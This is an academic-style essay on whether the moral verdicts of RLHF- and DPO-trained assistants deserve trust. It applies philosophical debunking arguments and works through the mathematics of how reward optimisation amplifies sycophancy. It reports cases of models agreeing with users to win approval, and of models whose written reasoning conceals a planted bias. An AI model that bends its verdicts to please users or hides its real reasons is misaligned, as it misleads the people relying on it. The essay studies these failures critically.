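# Approval-seeking as a reason to distrust the moral verdicts of preference-trained language models

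## Preference training and debunking arguments: the background

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these assistants moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much a grown child owes a difficult parent, and the assistants often reply with a verdict.

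Preference training partly shapes a model's moral verdicts. It includes any stage of training that pushes the model toward responses that evaluators, whether people or other models, prefer. Approval is an evaluator's preference for a response, whatever the reason, and an evaluator can prefer a moral answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct.

Philosophers have raised a similar problem about human moral beliefs. Some of these beliefs seem to come from processes with no bearing on moral truth, and a person who discovers this about one of her beliefs seems to have a reason to hold it less firmly. An argument that a judgment deserves less trust because of how it was formed is called a debunking argument. Whether one succeeds against an assistant's moral verdicts depends on how the training works and on what such arguments require.

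### From raw text to a moral verdict

Suppose a woman's mother has dementia and asks every evening when her husband is coming home. He died two years ago. The woman asks an assistant whether it is wrong to tell her mother that he is working late.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The collection contains a lot of text relevant to the woman's question, including carers' forums, nursing guidance, advice columns and essays on Kant and lying. A pretrained model can continue text in any of these styles. A prompt that looks like a forum thread will probably draw out the view that a kind lie does no harm, and one that looks like a seminar paper may draw out the opposite view. At this stage nobody has rewarded the model for pleasing anyone, though the people who wrote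 the text may have been trying to please their own readers.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write or select example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and the model is trained on these by the same method of prediction. Afterwards it replies to the woman, whereas the pretrained model might have added three more forum posts in her style. If one of the examples dealt with a white lie, the model was also trained on its writer's opinion of white lies.

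The stage that matters most here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes as the common way of training assistants on human judgments. Crowd-workers, called raters, see several responses to one prompt and mark the one they prefer. Given the woman's question, a rater might see one response that calls the lie a kindness and another that calls it a deception and suggests talking about the father instead. Suppose the rater picks the first. She may think it is right, or she may pick it only because it is gentler, better laid out, or what she told her own mother. The data set records which response she picked but not why.

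The developer then fits a reward model to many such choices. (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model.) This is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. In the usual set-up, the difference between two responses' numbers fixes the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula gives a probability of 50% when A and B have equal scores, 73% when A scores one point more, and 88% when A leads by two points. Fitting means adjusting the network until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters mostly liked the gentle answer, the reward model will tend to score gentle answers to similar questions higher, whether the raters liked the verdict or the tone.

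In reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because optimisation without one tends to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The woman's exact question probably never came up in training, so the answer she gets reflects what the model generalised from a large number of comparisons, some about ethics and many about code or travel plans.

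Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. The developer trains the assistant directly on the same pairs, raising the probability of the response the rater chose relative to the one she rejected, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. In the formula above, β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) replaces r(A), where π(A) is the probability that the assistant now gives to response A, π₀(A) is the probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant. Strictly speaking, nobody scores an answer in DPO, but each pair still records the rater's approval without her reasons for it.

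Either method can replace the rater with an AI grader, a model that judges responses during training, usually against written instructions. An instruction to prefer the more honest response might favour the second answer to the woman, while an instruction to prefer the more considerate one might favour the first. Whose approval counts then depends on the people who wrote the instructions and on the grader's own training, which may have included RLHF.

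Sharma and colleagues point out that training recipes vary and that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the mix of prompts and the reward model. They use "sycophancy" only for cases where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. The case of the woman and her mother concerns moral sycophancy, in which a model fits its moral verdict to what the user believes or wants to hear, without a reason that bears on the verdict.

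### What a debunking argument claims

The history of a belief usually has no bearing on whether it is well founded. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if this were true, it would cast no doubt on those views, and a critic who rejected them without finding flaws in Marx's reasons would commit the genetic fallacy. But some origins do matter. A belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified because coins have no connection with the truth, and someone who learns that she formed a belief this way cannot reasonably carry on as before. Kahane calls such processes "off track", though most are less random than a coin flip. His everyday example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would also admire the very opposite.

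His general schema has two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: process X explains a person's belief that p.
- Off-track premise (Kahane's name for it is the epistemic premise): X does not track the truth about p.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes a simple case that the philosopher Richard Joyce offered in 2006. A pill makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. You have long believed this, and now you learn that somebody once slipped you the pill. Joyce thinks this is enough "to place this belief on the dubious list", although Napoleon did lose. He thinks human moral beliefs are in the same position, because the best evolutionary account of how people came to have them does not assume that any of them are true.

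Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use an evolutionary argument against a narrower target, deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but impermissible to push a man onto the track to save the same five. Greene suggests, as Kahane reports it, that violence at close quarters is old enough for evolution to have selected a strong aversion to it, whereas killing at a distance is too recent to trigger such a response. Singer argues that it has no moral significance that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not. He has also used a historical version of the argument. *Genealogy beyond Debunking* (Prescott-Couch, 2023) cites his remark that current views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia may simply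 reflect two thousand years of Christian dominance.

Sharon Street's version starts from the most sweeping premise. She argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that human values are saturated with the influence of natural selection, since creatures who saw danger to themselves as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to do harm, left few descendants. If moral truths are independent of what anyone values, then letting selection shape one's values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. A defender of independent moral truths could reply that selection favoured ancestors who were good at grasping them. Street thinks a rival explanation is simpler and clearer. Judging that a favour deserves a return got people to return favours, which helped them survive and reproduce, and it would have helped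 just as much if the judgment were false. She concludes that moral truth cannot be independent of human attitudes in the way her opponents suppose, not that moral judgments are worthless.

These arguments depend on their causal premises, which are speculative in the human case. Kahane describes the evolutionary stories as a long way from supplying the empirical detail they need. He also requires that the off-track process leave no room for anything truth-tracking to contribute, since every belief has something off track in its history. Had Einstein been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this does not discredit relativity. The argument also fails if a belief with a disreputable origin later acquires good reasons and those reasons now sustain it. The causes of beliefs are easier to study in assistants than in people, because a developer can compare a model before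 and after preference training, while nobody can rerun human evolution without the pressure to reproduce.

On what Sinclair calls the minimal account, a process is off-track, meaning it fails to track moral truth, when the resulting judgments can be explained without assuming that they are true. He argues that this alone proves little. Suppose that an evolved moral capacity and the agony Jones caused completely explain the judgment that his act of torture is wrong, without any mention of wrongness. If the agony is what makes the act wrong, a person who responds to the agony is still responding indirectly to the wrongness, and would not have condemned a harmless act. Something similar could be true of raters. A rater who prefers an answer because it spares an old woman pointless grief may be responding to exactly what makes the answer right, even if the rater never thinks of the word "right".

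Kahane adds that such arguments assume moral objectivism, the view that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, because otherwise there would be no independent truths for a process to fail to track. Sinclair thinks they need only assume that moral judgments can be justified. That weaker assumption looks sufficient for a worry about assistants' moral verdicts. Someone who thinks morality depends on what people would accept after careful thought can still doubt that a crowd-worker's quick click is a good guide to it.

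### Undercutting a verdict and showing it false

Kahane stresses that a successful argument of this form does not show that the debunked belief is false. It leaves a person without justification for believing p, but gives her no justification for believing the opposite. Epistemologists say that the argument undercuts the belief by removing its support, whereas a rebutting reason would count directly against the belief. Suppose the woman learns that the assistant approved of her evening lie largely because raters like to hear that they are doing fine. She has lost a reason to think the lie harmless, but she still needs a reason to think it wrong. That would have to be something about the lie itself, for instance that her mother remembers the promise at midnight and waits at the door.

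In writing about Nietzsche's history of morality, Prescott-Couch describes two related possibilities. An origin story may do no more than prompt reassessment, as when a man realises he values classical music only because everyone around him does, and sees that he has never thought about it. The story is not evidence for or against the music, and a friend's question could have had the same effect. But an origin can also be some evidence that a belief is false, if the people it came from were systematically wrong about such matters. Evaluators' approval would count against a moral verdict in this way only if they tended to prefer the wrong moral answer, which is a much stronger claim than that they sometimes prefer an answer for irrelevant reasons.

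### Considered judgments

Debunking arguments have most force when people have no further reasons to give for their moral judgments. Two people who disagree about whether a harmless deception is wrong in itself, for example, may each trace their view back to an intuition. Moral philosophers handle intuitions by a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. One starts from particular judgments one is confident in and looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a firm judgment, one may give up the principle, or the judgment if the principle is more convincing, and one continues until principles and judgments fit together. Rawls adds in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition) that a person is especially likely to give up a judgment when she finds an explanation of it that undermines her confidence in it. Debunking arguments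 offer explanations of this kind.

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) set conditions that a moral judgment must meet to serve as a starting point. The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment for deciding one way rather than the other, and must not stand to gain from it personally. Rawls imposed these two conditions because fear and partiality are known obstacles to judging justly. The judge must also have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and the verdict must be stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same one on similar cases at other times. Rawls even excluded hypothetical cases, which would rule out the trolley problem. *A Theory of Justice*, published two decades later, keeps the core of the list. It sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand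 to gain one way or the other. The remaining judgments are considered judgments, which people make when none of the usual reasons for getting a case wrong applies.

Street doubts that this kind of reflection can correct a bad starting point. People can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, so if natural selection distorted all of them, the judgments used for testing are distorted too. Rawls's filter was never meant to address that problem. It considers the circumstances of a particular judgment but not the origin of the judge's moral sense. The *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* states that its method does not depend on whether considered judgments come from moral insight or from emotional attitudes with psychological and social causes.

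Rawls's filter for considered judgments excludes those made when the judge is frightened or stands to gain from the answer. A person who was frightened on Monday can look at the same case calmly on Tuesday, and Tuesday's judgment counts. A preference-trained assistant is harder to classify. When it answers a user's moral question, it usually receives no score for that answer, so the judgment seems to pass. But during reinforcement learning every answer it produced was scored, and each score altered the disposition that now produces its answers. On a narrow reading of the filter, only the conditions of the present answer matter. On a wider reading, the conditions of training matter too, which raises the question of whether any moral verdict can count as a considered judgment when it comes from a system rewarded for pleasing someone in every practice case.

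## The argument from approval, premise by premise

Anyone who wants to count the conditions of training against a model's moral verdicts needs an argument that connects the two. In numbered form, the argument from approval runs like this:

1. Optimisation for approval largely explains the model's moral verdicts.
2. Approval is off-track: an evaluator's preference for a response has no suitable connection with whether the moral verdict in it is true.
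3. Nothing independent of approval vindicates the verdicts.
4. So the verdicts carry little or no evidential weight.

A verdict's evidential weight is how much learning of it should change someone's confidence about the moral question. The first two premises are Kahane's causal and off-track premises, applied to an assistant instead of a human believer. The third rules out the exception he makes for beliefs that later acquire good reasons.

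No single published work seems to set out all four steps, though a longer search might find one. The version above combines parts that different writers published separately. Among recent papers, *Against Coercion* (2026) comes closest. It argues that RLHF rewards a model for maximising an approval signal based on superficial formatting, apparent confidence and raters' biases "rather than normative ground truth", which is roughly premises 1 and 2. But the paper concludes that RLHF does not align a model with any coherent ethical framework, and whether to believe one particular verdict is a narrower question.

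### Plato's beast

The oldest version of the argument is in Plato's *Republic* (493a–c), where Socrates compares the sophists, who educated young Athenians for a fee, to a man who keeps a powerful beast. The keeper learns which noises the animal makes and what angers or calms it, including the noises other people make. After years of this he calls his knowledge wisdom, turns it into a system and starts teaching it. He has no idea which of the beast's desires are just. He calls whatever pleases it good and whatever annoys it bad, and he cannot explain either word in any other way.

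The beast is the Athenian public. Earlier, Socrates describes how the public trains people directly. Crowds in assemblies, law courts and theatres shout their praise and blame until a young man agrees with them about what is honourable, and no private teaching can counteract this. After describing the beast, he says that anyone who gives the crowd authority over his poetry or politics will have to produce what it likes. He asks his companion Adeimantus whether any argument he has heard that what the crowd likes is really good was not "simply ridiculous". Adeimantus says he has heard none and does not expect to.

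All three premises are there in outline. The beast's pleasure explains the keeper's verdicts, that pleasure has no bearing on goodness, and the keeper has nothing else to support those verdicts. Socrates also allows for luck, saying that if a character does turn out well in such a city, divine providence deserves the credit.

The comparison is persuasive largely because it uses an animal. A beast has no view about justice, so its pleasure can't be a response to justice, whereas raters have moral views and may prefer an answer because they think it is right. This difference would not have impressed Plato, who thought the multitude incapable of philosophy, but anyone who doesn't share his low opinion of them needs another reason to accept premise 2.

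### What each premise requires

Preference training changes what an assistant writes, but Premise 1 is about its verdicts. Suppose a developer trained an assistant twice from the same starting point, once with raters who like reassurance and once with raters who like candour, then asked both versions the woman's question about lying to her mother. If both call the lie a kindness and the only difference is that one says so more warmly, approval explains the tone but not the verdict. Premise 1 requires the verdicts to differ, at least on a good share of moral questions.

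The obvious other source of a model's moral verdicts is the text it learned from before any rater saw its answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production. The model may propose exotic materials, but it will never propose human flesh, because its training on human writing makes the idea too implausible. This is a thought experiment, and the paper's claim that the probability is zero is surely too strong, but it describes how a model could have a moral restraint that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If the account is roughly right, premise 1 is weakest for verdicts that almost all writers share and more plausible for contested ones, where a little feedback from raters could decide the answer.

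The model's own explanation will not show which is the case. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. It cites research in which a planted bias led models to an answer, and their written reasoning justified that answer without mentioning the bias. An assistant could approve of the lie because the daughter plainly hoped it would, and still write two good paragraphs about the mother's peace of mind.

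Premise 1 also has to cover training without human raters. Anthropic reports that Claude generates training data, including rankings of possible responses, using the company's constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. Here the approval comes from an AI grader. Premise 1 may still be true of such a system, but evidence that crowd-workers are careless would no longer support premise 2. The debunker would have to show that the people who wrote the constitution, or the model applying it, were off-track as well.

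A developer could also try to make premise 1 false deliberately. Perez and Long, in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), proposed this for a related problem, how far to trust a model's statements about whether it is conscious. They suggested using a text classifier to find such statements and discard them from the training examples, so that RLHF would neither reward nor punish them. Developers would also leave out disputed claims like "AIs can never be conscious" but could still reward facts that anyone can check. They could do the same with contested moral verdicts. This would probably be only a partial fix, since an assistant rewarded for agreeing with users about their business plans may also agree with them about moral questions.

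For approval to be off-track, as premise 2 claims, raters' preferences must carry almost no information about which moral answer is right. *Against Coercion* infers that the signal contains no moral truth because evaluators are fallible, biased and often unable to judge complex arguments. But a fallible judge who is right more often than not still provides evidence. The paper also observes that moral philosophers, psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists cannot agree on one list of human values. That makes premise 2 hard to establish and equally hard to refute, because there is no agreed set of right answers to check the raters against.

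For premise 3, much depends on what counts as independent, and reasons that the user can check for herself do count. If the assistant says that the lie may leave her mother waiting at the door half the night, the woman can go and look. If this is true, she has a reason to tell her mother something else, and that reason does not depend on the assistant's reliability. So the argument from approval affects the verdict when it is taken on the assistant's word, but the assistant's reasons can still be judged on their merits.

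Consistency is weaker evidence for a model's moral verdicts than it appears to be. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model argued moral dilemmas, compared pairs of its own arguments for quality, and was rewarded according to the results. The developers hoped that better arguments would lead to better judgments. The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve on separate tests, and it accepted users' framing of a dilemma more often. Human approval was not the direct reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about premise 1. It is still a reason not to assume that a consistent answer has been shown to be correct.

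Agreement with people who have thought hard about a case is better evidence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared rubrics that leading models and people had written for analysing moral cases, and found that the models' rubrics captured 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. Writing a rubric takes more thought than clicking on the better of two replies, so this is some independent support, and premise 3 looks too strong if it rules out any such support. But listing considerations is only part of reaching a verdict. Someone can name everything that matters about the evening lie and still weigh it to suit the person asking. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes a stricter test, which challenges individual steps of a model's argument with the critical questions suited to that type of argument, on the assumption that imitated reasoning will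 fail under them.

### Superfluity and exclusion

Philosophers have used a similar argument against the idea that language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines attempts to explain away apparent signs of a mind by pointing to how a model came about, and divides them into superfluity and exclusion arguments. In a superfluity argument, the model's history already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to suppose a mind as well. For example, a model that learned to predict text full of people describing their experiences will produce such descriptions whether or not it has experiences. In an exclusion argument, the history is the wrong type to produce the mental state at all. The paper's example is the 2021 claim by the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors that models cannot understand language because their training never included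 sharing thoughts with a listener.

The argument from approval is mainly a superfluity argument. If raters' preferences fully explain why the assistant approves of the evening lie, we need not suppose that its verdict responds to anything that makes the lie right or wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues set two tests for arguments like this. The debunking explanation must be incompatible with the explanation it is supposed to replace, and it must be the better of the two.

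Many debunking explanations fail the test of competition because they are compatible with the explanation they are meant to replace. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" takes some logic, so the fact that a model was trained to predict words does not show that it cannot reason. Similarly, if raters reward attention to the mother's distress, a model can win their approval by attending to it, and its verdict can be explained by both the approval and the distress. The two explanations compete only where raters reward something with no bearing on the moral question, such as agreement with the person asking.

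The second test rules out explanations that would fit any output. "It was trained to predict the next word" is simple, but it predicts no output in particular, which Grzankowski and colleagues regard as a serious drawback. "It was trained for approval" has the same weakness, since the debunker would have said this too if the assistant had condemned the lie. An experimenter can test the narrower hypothesis that the assistant sides with whoever is asking, because it predicts a different verdict when the woman's brother describes the same evenings and says that the lying has to stop.

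The exclusion version holds that a system trained to please cannot make moral judgments, however good its answers are. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) comes close to this view. It sorts models' moral explanations by stage of moral development and finds them bunched at the highest stages regardless of a model's size or training, whereas most human adults are at the fourth. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The paper hypothesizes that alignment training gives a model the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". The mismatch between justifications and choices is a good reason to doubt that the justifications drive the choices. But treating the bunching as evidence against genuine moral reasoning assumes that such reasoning must develop as it does in people. Grzankowski and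 colleagues think exclusion arguments usually rest on contestable assumptions like this about necessary conditions.

Even a sound exclusion argument would not settle how much weight a verdict deserves. If a model's verdicts were right often enough, they would be evidence even if the model were incapable of moral judgment, just as a barometer is useful to sailors though it understands nothing about the weather. A model with real moral understanding would still be poor evidence if it told users what they hoped to hear. Grzankowski and colleagues note that RLHF may well teach a model to represent human psychology, because the reward model estimates human preferences. An assistant needs some grasp of psychology to work out how the lie affects the mother, and that would also help it guess what the daughter would like to be told.

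### How far a verdict should move someone

Invented numbers make the premises easier to compare. Take moral questions with two possible answers, one of them right, and a person who begins with even odds between them. On 75% of these questions raters favour the right answer, and the model gives the answer raters favour 95% of the time. Its verdict is right if it copies a right preference or fails to copy a wrong one:

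0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725

Hearing the verdict should therefore raise the person's confidence in that answer from 50% to 72.5%. Approval explains nearly everything this model says about morality, so premise 1 is true of it, but its verdicts are still useful because premise 2 is false. If raters were right half the time, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the verdict would not be evidence either way. If they were right only 40% of the time, the probability would be 41%, and the person should lean slightly against the verdict.

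Now add moral sycophancy. Suppose that when a user states a side, the model simply takes that side half the time, and otherwise answers as before. Suppose too that users' sides are independent of the truth, so that they are right half the time. If a user is right, the model agrees with her with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.725 = 0.8625. If she is wrong, it still agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.6375. Her confidence after hearing it agree should be:

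0.8625 / (0.8625 + 0.6375) = 0.575

Agreement is now much weaker evidence than before, but opposition is exactly as strong. A model that is following the user never opposes her, so an opposing verdict can come only from the half of cases in which the model answers as it would have done anyway, and it is right 72.5% of the time. In this example the model opposes the user in one conversation out of four.

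A user who already has grounds for her view can apply the same ratios to her own odds. If she starts out 60% confident, the model's agreement multiplies her odds by 0.8625/0.6375, or about 1.35, which raises her confidence to about 67%. Its opposition divides her odds by about 2.6, which lowers her confidence to about 36%.

The example assumes that raters as a group favor the right answer on 75% of questions and the wrong one on the rest. If individual raters instead made mistakes at random a quarter of the time, a reward model fitted to many comparisons would average out most of them, and the assistant could be right far more often than any one rater. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that raters have in common, and neither does asking the assistant the same question five times.

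Using frequencies also avoids a problem with defining "off-track". The natural way to state premise 2 is that raters would have preferred the same answers even if the moral truth had been different. This test works for ordinary facts, since a clock stopped at noon would show noon even if it were two o'clock. But many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been different. If cruelty for fun could not have been right, it is unclear what it means to ask which answers raters would have preferred if it had been. On one standard treatment, any conditional that begins from an impossibility is true. It is then true both that the raters would have changed their preferences and that they would have kept them, so the test cannot distinguish good judgment from random guessing.

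The calculation keeps the moral truth fixed, varies the questions, and counts how often the preferred answer is the right one. A tester can also vary the facts of a single case. If a rater accepts the evening lie when the mother forgets it within minutes but objects when it keeps her at the door, the rater is responding to something that seems to matter. Either way, the tester has to rely on other moral judgments, which is the limit Street saw in reflection generally. Someone who thinks every moral judgment is equally suspect cannot run either test, but she also has no particular reason to single out the assistant.

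### Which verdicts, and whose trust

The argument can target all of a model's moral verdicts or only the pleasing ones. The broad version depends on whether premise 2 is true of raters in general. The narrow version can succeed even if raters are good judges, since in the example the model's agreement lost most of its value even though raters had a 75% success rate. Pleasing verdicts should include those that people in general like to hear. The woman may have given no opinion about the lie, but an assistant can guess that a tired carer would rather hear that she is doing nothing wrong.

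Treating pleasing and displeasing verdicts differently needs a justification, because the same training shaped both. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes this point about statements of inner experience. When a model denies having feelings, people tend to accept the denial as evidence, but when it claims to have them, they dismiss the claim as a product of training. A user could easily treat moral verdicts in a similar way, keeping the ones she likes and blaming the raters for the rest, which is the reverse of what the narrow version of the argument recommends. Being more skeptical of agreement is justified because a habit of siding with the user can produce agreement but not opposition. If raters came to reward displays of independence, a model might learn to object in order to seem independent, and its objections would deserve a discount too.

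A user can also draw on sources other than the assistant, including her own judgment. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the outputs of AI systems should count as contributory reasons, which a person weighs along with her other reasons, and should not replace her own judgment. On this view, the argument from approval lowers the weight of one reason among several. It would matter far more to a user who had left the whole question to the assistant.

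It is harder to say whether the model should trust its own verdicts, because it has no separate moral faculty with which to check them. An assistant convinced that its moral verdicts were worthless would still have to say something to the woman. If it adopted her opinion, it would be deferring to her, which is the fault that makes agreement worth so little in the example. It would be more sensible to tell her that it is unsure and set out the considerations on each side. But even that modesty could be a product of training, if raters like modest answers.

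Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a related problem. They examine how evolutionary debunking arguments, which they say the alignment literature had not discussed, complicate the choice of what values to give an AI system. The most ambitious argument would conclude that human values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. Developers would then have nothing to aim at, since even the decision to aim at "whatever the true moral theory says" is a value judgment of the discredited sort. Dale and Saad think such global arguments are arguably the least plausible, partly because rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than overhauling a large part of what one believes. A user can stop relying on an assistant's moral verdicts without overhauling much, whereas a model that applied the global argument to itself would be giving up all its moral views.

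They also consider using debunking arguments to filter the preferences that developers use. If some people's preferences come from prejudices about in-groups and out-groups, and a debunking argument discredits those prejudices, perhaps those preferences should not count. For raters, this means training can go wrong in a second way. A rater might ignore flattery and formatting, choose the answer she sincerely thinks right, and still pass on a distortion in her own moral sense.

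Dale and Saad discuss RLHF only briefly. They doubt that feedback on everyday behaviour would teach a system to handle debunking arguments well, since ordinary adults receive feedback all their lives and nobody would stake an important decision on how one of them reacted to such an argument. They would rather use RLHF to train systems to get a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action. Approval here means permission, and the argument from approval is no objection to requiring it, because an overseer can usefully restrain a system without being a good guide to moral truth.

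They do foresee a system that applies debunking arguments to its own values. The system would know that its developers shaped those values, and that people often influence one another's values in ways unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad compare this to how strict parents or religious teachers can provoke the rebellion they were trying to prevent. They conclude that it is safer for AI systems to respond too little to debunking arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. This advice covers how a system should change its values but leaves open how confident it should be in any given verdict. A model could keep its commitment to honesty and still tell the woman that it is not confident in its view of her evening lie.

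Their proposed safeguard is a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only with a high level of agreement. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality, read fabricated evidence of a disreputable evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against prevents it. Whether this would protect against approval-seeking depends on where the members' errors come from. Three copies of one model share its original preference training, and fine-tuning them to argue for different moral theories might not remove a common habit of pleasing the questioner.

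## Does preference training explain the verdicts?

Premise 1 of the argument from approval is that optimisation for approval largely explains a model's moral verdicts. Two kinds of research bear on this causal claim. Theorists can calculate how optimising for a given reward will change a model's answers. Experimenters can look for the point at which a behaviour appears, because some developers publish copies of a model saved throughout its training.

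### What optimisation does to a starting model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate when training on a learned reward makes a model agree with its users more. They treat RLHF as an idealised problem. For each prompt x, the developer chooses the probabilities π(y | x) of the possible responses y so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

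Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. The constant β sets the strength of the optimisation, since a larger β means a smaller penalty for straying. (It is the inverse of the constant called β in the DPO formula above.) The problem has an exact solution:

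π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the woman whose mother has dementia adds that she thinks the evening lie is fine. Let every answer that affirms her view have reward 1, let every answer that corrects her have reward 0.5, and let β be 2. The weights are then e² ≈ 7.39 for affirming and e¹ ≈ 2.72 for correcting. If the starting model affirms 40% of the time, the trained model's rate is

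0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72) ≈ 0.64

If the starting model affirms only 2% of the time, the same reward and the same β raise the rate to about 5%.

Training multiplied both models' odds of affirming by about 2.72, which added 1 to their log-odds. The 40% model went from −0.41 to 0.59 and the 2% model from −3.89 to −2.89. This gives a rough way to separate the starting model's contribution to a verdict from the effect of approval. Approval made affirming the more likely answer for the 40% model but hardly changed the 2% model, which fits the guess in the previous section that raters matter most on contested moral questions. How much they matter depends on β, though. With β = 6 the two models would affirm 93% and 29% of the time, and outsiders rarely know how strongly a developer optimized for approval.

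Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g(x, y) be any feature of a response that one can score, such as whether it affirms the user's view. Then

E_β[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes a feature more common exactly when, among the responses the starting model would already give, those with the feature tend to have higher reward weights. For a yes-or-no feature with starting frequency p, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of responses with and without the feature. The product p(1 − p) is 0.24 when p is 40% and about 0.02 when p is 2%, which is why the model that started at 2% moved so little. The theorem holds for any feature, so g could also be "calls the lie acceptable", regardless of the user's opinion. If raters like lenient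 verdicts in general, training will make verdicts more lenient for all users.

When β is small, affirming answers become more common if their average reward exceeds that of correcting answers, and less common if it falls short. Strong optimisation can break this rule, because the exponential weight favours rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose every affirming answer has reward 1, while 19 corrections in 20 have reward 0 and the remaining one, beautifully written, has reward 3. Corrections have an average reward of only 0.15, so weak optimisation favours affirming. If 40% of a model's answers are affirming before optimisation, that share rises to 48% with β = 1 but falls to 19% with β = 2.

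### How raters tilt the reward

Only comparisons between an affirming answer and a correcting one can create a gap in learned reward between the two groups, so Shapira and colleagues define labeller bias on those mixed pairs. The bias, B(x), is the average over these pairs of log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers the affirming answer. If the reward model can fit the raters' probabilities exactly, B(x) equals the gap in average reward. The gap of 0.5 in the example therefore corresponds to raters who pick the affirming answer 62% of the time, a mild lean that was enough to take a divided model from 40% to 64%.

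Affirming answers can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose 90% of affirming answers beat corrections 70% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that raters prefer them only once in 10,000 comparisons. Affirming answers then win 63% of the time overall, but B(x) is about −0.16, and weak optimisation makes the model affirm less. Raters' strong dislike of gross flattery can therefore outweigh their milder preference for agreement.

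The direction of the bias depends on the prompt. Raters who like to see a user's view endorsed will favour "the lie is fine" when the woman asks and "the lie has to stop" when her brother does. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove the problem, because the reward model can learn from both to score agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find a supportive answer kinder even when they don't share the user's view, or may share the view and reward the answer that matches it. They conjecture that if sharing the view matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they do not test this.

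They did test whether existing reward models have such a gap, using factual questions. They either added a user's wrong guess to the question ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, half under instructions to support the user and half under instructions to correct any mistake, and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar shares for all three reward models.

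The sign of the gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. Best-of-N optimises for reward without further training by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. A larger N made sycophantic answers more frequent on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction. A version of the test model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version from before that training.

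These results show that the mechanism operates, but they are weaker evidence of how much it explains. The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The two sets of instructions also produced answers with different tones, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. A rater could look up the answers to these questions but not a verdict on the evening lie. Kindness might therefore count for more in judging the lie, but this experiment can't confirm that.

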